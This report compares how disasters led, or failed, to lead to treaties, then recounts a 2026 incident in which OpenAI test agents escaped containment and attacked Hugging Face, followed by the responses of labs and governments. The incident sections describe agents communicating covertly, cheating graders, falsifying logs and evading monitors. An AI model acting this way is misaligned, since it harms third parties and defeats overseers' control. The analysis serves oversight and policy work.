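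Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the report and 13 years after the original hypothesis. By then DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits. It expected to be able to make substitutes, though they were not yet widely sold, and it stood to gain if a treaty forced its competitors to switch too. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but it also backed a strong treaty, and Secretary of State George Shultz argued for it.

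The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It let governments tighten the limits as the science and the substitutes improved, and they repeatedly did so. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. Governments clearly acted on the warning, and the treaty's modest start probably helped.

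### COVID-19 and the unfinished pandemic agreement

COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, it spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before most of the public. It still dominated politics. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. All of them dealt with the current emergency rather than trying to prevent another. This was a reasonable priority in 2020, but it means we can learn little about preparedness from the number of laws passed.

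Earlier outbreaks had led to more lasting changes. After SARS in 2003, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted stronger International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which they had been trying to revise since 1995. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 produced no new treaty, but it led governments and foundations to create CEPI, a fund for epidemic vaccines. CEPI was paying for Oxford University's work on a vaccine against a related coronavirus before COVID-19 appeared.

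Since COVID-19, countries have amended the health regulations again. On 20 May 2025, they also adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which provides for a global supply network for emergencies and a mechanism to coordinate funding. But Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and that it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

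Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators have failed to agree on it since July 2025 (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African countries insist that pathogen sharing and benefit sharing go ahead only together. They want pathogen data to stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using it. In September an EU negotiator warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations saw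 no reason to rush given the stakes.

The latest round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex ended on 13 November 2026 with a promise to finish it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be a year later than first planned and more than seven years after the pandemic began.

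Pandemic preparedness is also underfunded. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, reports that a declaration adopted by the UN General Assembly on 12 October 2026 puts the annual shortfall at $15 billion. The vote was 153 to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. A group of campaigners welcomed the vote but found few measurable or time-bound commitments in the text.

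More money for laboratories and vaccines would fix only some of what went wrong in the pandemic. A commission organised by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet* studied 20 countries' responses and found that technical plans had failed people in overcrowded housing or insecure work. In Indonesia, for example, people without a national ID number could not get vaccinated (Cullinan 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*).

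### Five conditions for a treaty

A comparison of these cases, written to help predict how governments would respond to an AI warning shot, proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. The scores below are judgements, and some are debatable.

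| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Political alignment | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Available solution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **Treaty** | None | Two in five months | One in 28 months | None | Adopted, not in force |

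An institution already existed in all five cases, so having one cannot explain why only some led to treaties, though it may explain how quickly the treaties came. The IAEA's members drafted two conventions in five months, and Cold War rivals probably could not have done that if they had also had to found a new body. But the WHO is just as well established, and its members have spent years on one agreement.

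Clear attribution is an even worse predictor of legal change. Everyone knew which reactors had failed at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and neither accident led to a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before scientists announced the results of a research flight campaign that tied the Antarctic ozone hole firmly to CFCs. In the response to COVID-19, the annex is held up because negotiators disagree about who should get the vaccines and on what terms, and they would still disagree if the virus's origin were certain. Some people instead blame the slow response on the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, which did damage relations between the United States and China.

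Cross-border harm fits the outcomes best, partly because of what the table measures, since countries rarely need a treaty to deal with a problem confined to one country. Political alignment fits nearly as well, but it is the condition most open to hindsight bias. Few people in 1981 would have expected the Reagan administration to champion a treaty against CFCs.

Whether a solution is available matters less than who has to give something up for it. The Chernobyl conventions required very little of governments. CFC limits looked expensive until substitutes were in sight, and then DuPont could profit from the limits. The Swiss proposal after Fukushima was ready to use but would have required costly work on old reactors. Under the pandemic annex, drug companies and rich countries would give up some control over vaccines, and poorer countries would give up control over samples, their main source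 of bargaining power.

The conditions are also not independent. Chernobyl's fallout met two of them at once, because it harmed other countries and could be traced to a Soviet reactor. It also helped with political alignment by putting the Soviet government under pressure to cooperate. The IAEA supplied both the institution and, through its guidelines, much of the solution. The five conditions Chernobyl met therefore amount to perhaps two or three separate advantages. Similarly, the prospect of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped with political alignment by winning support from industry and the American government. An event that lacks one condition is likely to lack others for the same reason.

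### Cases missing from the comparison

Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, but the table covers only five events. The conditions were also drawn from these events, so a good fit is unsurprising. They need to be tested on other events.

The cases are famous, usually because either the disaster or the response was unusually large. A fairer sample would include events like the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons. The fire spread radioactive material over England and parts of continental Europe a few months after the IAEA was founded. Britain introduced a licensing law for civilian reactors, but countries did not agree on a treaty about warning their neighbours of nuclear accidents for another 29 years.

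We cannot work out how often disasters change the law, because nobody has a full count of those that did not. Research on more ordinary disasters suggests that such change is uncommon. *A History of Extreme Flood Events* finds that minor changes may follow a flood, but governments rarely re-examine their policies, let alone overhaul them. Birkland's studies are more useful here than the treaty comparison because they cover whole types of disaster, including many earthquakes and hurricanes that changed little.

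Treaties are also a poor measure of success. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it changed how every American nuclear plant trains its operators, and INPO still inspects those plants more than 40 years later. Ebola produced no treaty either, but it led to CEPI, which gave vaccine makers a head start on COVID-19. The Pandemic Agreement would count as a success from the day countries adopted it, even though no country can sign it yet.

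## Incident reports: how AI labs responded to their models' break-ins in 2026

An AI lab can change how it tests its own models without waiting for a new law or treaty. In July 2026, AI agents that the American lab OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it from outside, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that it might be the last warning shot we get.

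OpenAI published dates for most of what its staff had noticed beforehand, so we can trace the warnings through the company almost day by day. But OpenAI wrote most of this record itself, after the event. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that state attorneys general had by then asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### What people noticed before the break-in

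The earliest warnings were general. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the two employees said the company then added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

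There may have been other warnings of this kind. The technology site The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had heard its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

Even allowing for hindsight, the emails are hard to dismiss, because the remedy was available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in.

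The later warnings were specific. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message appeared on 12 May, and an agent first succeeded in using a flaw to reach the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also noticed some instances of forbidden internet access.

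Accounts differ on which model was responsible for the events of 26 May. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) attributes them to a model that later took part in the break-in. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on an OpenAI conference talk, dates the start of the "highly persistent" model's training to 11 June. An earlier model therefore probably found the way out, and the later one could read the messages it had left. Either way, people at OpenAI had seen the problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

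On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service until it stopped working. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, but the technical report has it back online early on 6 July. The earlier date must be right, because the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

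This was single-loop learning, in that the responders corrected the fault they had found and the company restarted the same tests, assuming the agents would now stay inside. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Yet both the team in late May and the responders of 27 June had found it. Nobody had put these observations together, a failure that fits Turner's account of how disasters build up.

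### From the break-in to the disclosure

The date of the break-in depends on which event one counts. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and took over a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, on 9 July. They compromised Hugging Face's own systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face then cut off their access, ending the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

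On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI says in the technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison lists this contact under 16 July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, says that the companies did not communicate until about 20 July. Reuters probably meant the companies' first contact about OpenAI's own part in the attack. The technical report's date is the most specific, and OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail.

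OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from the security tool. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

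OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had not understood what was happening until a week after the attack ended, which was 55 days after 26 May.

Whether this was neglect depends on the warning. The team that saw the first signs in late May apparently did not get the news to the people who ran incident response, which was a failure of communication. The alert of 27 June comes closer to neglect, because it reached people who could advise stopping the test, and stopping one test would have caused little disruption. The on-call staff seem to have asked whether they had to stop it rather than whether it was safe to continue. NASA's managers also put the burden of proof on those who wanted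 to stop, on the evening before Challenger's last flight. The executives who received the emails had the most authority but the least specific evidence.

Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blamed people for all of it, pointing out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered its guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

### OpenAI's explanation and the outside investigation

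On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI described four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they cheated to earn a passing score, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

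METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They disagreed about the motive with OpenAI's technical report, which said the agents were looking for solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared it would reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's shorter summary partly supports this account, since it says that most of the agents already had the correct answer. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove one reason to break in, but it would not stop agents who already had them.

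The two accounts also differ on whether the agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had seen affected the logs its monitors read. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests by the agents. Both can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave METR. The discrepancy is worth resolving because OpenAI's main remedy relies on those records.

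The outside investigation was limited in time and scope. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later.

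Either way, the period did not cover what the team had seen in late May. OpenAI also excluded questions about its safeguards, response and planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why the staff let the tests continue. The only accounts of that come from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. But OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, so the investigation as first planned would probably have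 reached the wrong conclusions.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose its investigators and decided what they saw. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. Both criticisms are fair, and METR's own list of limitations supports them, but OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily.

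### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took emergency measures quickly once it understood the problem. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

It then went further, pausing some training of models meant for release, moving staff to security and safety work, and delaying its next model, Astra. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

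The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI still called the model "upcoming" on 26 August, and outside researchers were using GPT-6 Astra by October, when Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a physics test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a summary of the New York Times article, reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November. The conditions OpenAI set in August covered its own use of Astra models. It said it would monitor their reasoning whenever they had access to tools.

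OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment (training models to pursue the aims their makers intend) and incident response. Much of it appears under the repeated heading "Changes made", but OpenAI describes only some of the controls there as in place. It describes others as under way and says it is still "developing" some tools.

The most promising change is a new rule for a monitor's most severe alerts. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June the responders had already traced the alert to real activity, so this rule would have required them to stop the test if the alert had been classified as that severe. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI classifies alerts, and in August it was still working out its severity levels. NASA had a similar weakness after Challenger, when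 it came to classify foam strikes as a familiar problem.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert alone would also not have been enough, as the one in June shows. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), outside evaluators found in October that agents could have evaded the new monitoring.

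The controls also have to hold against stronger models than the ones that escaped in July. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the Astra models' safeguards and had no defenders on the network.

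### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

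The three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up. They also denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

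OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Each dismissal may also have had a different reason.

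OpenAI's new procedures rely partly on staff to report odd behaviour and to stop expensive work on incomplete evidence. If they believe that three colleagues lost their jobs for raising concerns, some will hesitate, whether or not that is true. A fall in internal reports after October would suggest this had happened, though it could also mean there were fewer problems to report.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside assessors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, but people still disagree about whether it gave assessors enough access.

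### Assessors inside the labs

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

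Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. They may also publicly describe the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds these arrangements much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but is glad they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them.

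In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access.

These arrangements do address a real gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Short visits can also miss incidents. A six-week assessment that began on 26 May would have ended on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

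The table gives the furthest stage that each measure had reached by early December 2026.

| Measure | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the main model in the attack | Implemented | OpenAI stopped its training and use on 25 July |
| Pausing the training of new models | Implemented, but temporary | Some research was already resuming in August |
| Isolating risky tests more strongly | Partly implemented | OpenAI describes some controls as built and others as under way |
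| Monitoring the reasoning of the strongest models | Implemented | Outside evaluators found ways around it in October |
| Pausing work after 30 minutes unless a severe alert proves false | Implemented | It needs a record of staff stopping real work |
| Changing alignment training | Partly implemented | OpenAI was adding some of the changes to its next models |
| Defining severity levels for alerts | Announced | OpenAI was still developing them in August |
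| Shutting tests down automatically | Announced | OpenAI was still building this in August |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Announced | The companies agreed terms in November |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Implemented | Anthropic had given them access by 15 October |

No measure has yet been shown to prevent another break-in. Showing that one does may take years, because a few months without a break-in would be weak evidence, like the shuttle's safe returns. Deliberate attempts to defeat the controls can show sooner whether they work, and the October exercise showed that the monitoring was not yet good enough.

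### Whether other labs learned from OpenAI

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed break-ins by their own models by the end of September. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic and Meta to admit theirs. If so, the other labs at least learned to look for the problem or to admit it. They may also have disclosed incidents they already knew about because of legal and press attention.

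Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

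In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a similar case. In September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had also confirmed one.

These cases are weak evidence of whether the labs learned from OpenAI's news, because any break-in before 21 July came before that warning. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, so it had had at most nine days to act on the news when those break-ins happened. The timing of the break-ins announced later is less certain, since a company that searches its old records in August may find one from the spring. Whether models escape from tests that the labs set up after July would be better evidence.

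OpenAI's agents got around controls that it had tested, while Anthropic's models used a connection that should not have been there, so copying OpenAI's technical fixes would not necessarily have corrected Anthropic's mistake. Both companies could have benefited from better monitoring of their models and a rule for stopping a test when something looked wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has long criticised its approach to safety, blamed the incidents on poor security and careless training. But he added that the other companies were not much better, according to 杨.

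Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

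These warnings were recorded before any disaster, so nobody can later dismiss them as hindsight. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

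## The public record: how governments responded to AI failures and misuse

Most AI law covers models that companies sell or publish. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research, so it was unclear whether the company had to report the attack to any government.

### Duties to report an incident

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI was offering Sol in Europe at the time, it may have had to report Sol's share of the damage.

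Even then, OpenAI could have argued that the incident was not "serious" under the Act, whose definition includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The agents took full control of at least one Hugging Face server and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether that is serious harm to property is debatable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, so it also covers models that a lab has not released. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report would have been due by about 4 August.

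But the California law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way. The reports are also confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one.

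New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but its requirements were not due to take effect until January 2027.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law required AI labs to report such incidents or to be able to stop their models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its model was responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency.

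A bipartisan bill proposed by US House lawmakers would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for AI companies without a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for those that disobeyed a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill defines a loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend.

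A kill switch would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could already shut down its own models, but neither the company nor the department knew the agents were OpenAI's until the attack was over. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). A report in late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet, might have helped more than a kill switch.

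Another bill introduced that day, the FRONTIER Act, deals more directly with detection. Its requirements, which would be stricter for larger developers, include independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Congress had been working on these ideas before the break-in. In June, two of the FRONTIER Act's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had published a draft framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a reporting bill from 25 June. This fits Kingdon's idea of proposals waiting for a problem. The break-in did influence what followed.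 Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and hold a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before November's midterms "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the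 House floor.

The House did pass a bill that week on how data centres affect electricity prices, but it would only require state regulators to consider a new standard for charging the centres. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections. Higher electricity bills affect far more voters than a break-in at a software company.

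### The Senate hearing and the liability bill

On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on AI agents that hack. By then the labs had disclosed several break-ins, some into government websites. Hawley invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was already holding dozens of meetings with members of Congress.

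The senators disagreed mostly along party lines, though Hawley was an exception. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Democrats asking for mandatory standards and most Republicans warning against falling behind China. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of the witnesses, responded to what went wrong at OpenAI by asking Congress to require labs to host outside evaluators during development and to preserve their agents' written reasoning.

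Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing consumer-protection and tort law (the law on compensating people for harm) could cover the labs. Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking offences can require proof of intent and legislators wrote them for human hackers. Ohm also recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful.

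Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Hawley said developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

A lab's expected costs could be much lower under a recklessness rule than under strict liability. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage to other companies. Under strict liability, the lab's expected cost is $5 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on removing the danger. If courts would find the lab reckless in only one case in five, the expected cost under a recklessness rule falls to $1 million. That rule still encourages cheap precautions, since taking them helps a lab avoid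 being found reckless. Either rule would shift some of the cost of the damage to the lab running the test, which should change its behaviour if it ignores warnings out of self-interest.

### The state attorneys general

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, acting without a new law, told OpenAI to keep its records of the Hugging Face break-in. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that these records included notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) identifies all 15 attorneys general as Republicans. Their letter also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely. OpenAI had blocked the test two weeks earlier, so the demand mainly set a condition for restarting.

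Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, which a company can't simply ignore. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer-protection laws, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Those laws are an awkward basis for the case because no consumer had bought the research model and the direct victims were other companies. The investigation could still uncover internal documents that OpenAI left out of its own report.

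States have gone further in cases about children and other ordinary users, where consumer-protection law fits much better. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), reported that a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, a month before the break-in, about matters including minors, health data and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users). On 14 October, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

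### The White House

President Trump's position changed several times in the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) described him as largely brushing off the concerns. On 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026).

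In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if Trump would accept light rules but not strict ones, but they make it hard to predict whether he would sign a particular bill.

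The executive branch can act quickly when it wants to. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

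This was a stronger measure than any the federal government is known to have imposed on OpenAI after the July break-in, even though the Amazon finding was only a demonstration. One legal reason may be that export controls limit who can use a model, so they would not have helped with an internal one. The June order was temporary, so it does not count as uptake.

### Where the measures stood in early December

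| Measure | Furthest known step | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | Votes in both chambers and a signature |
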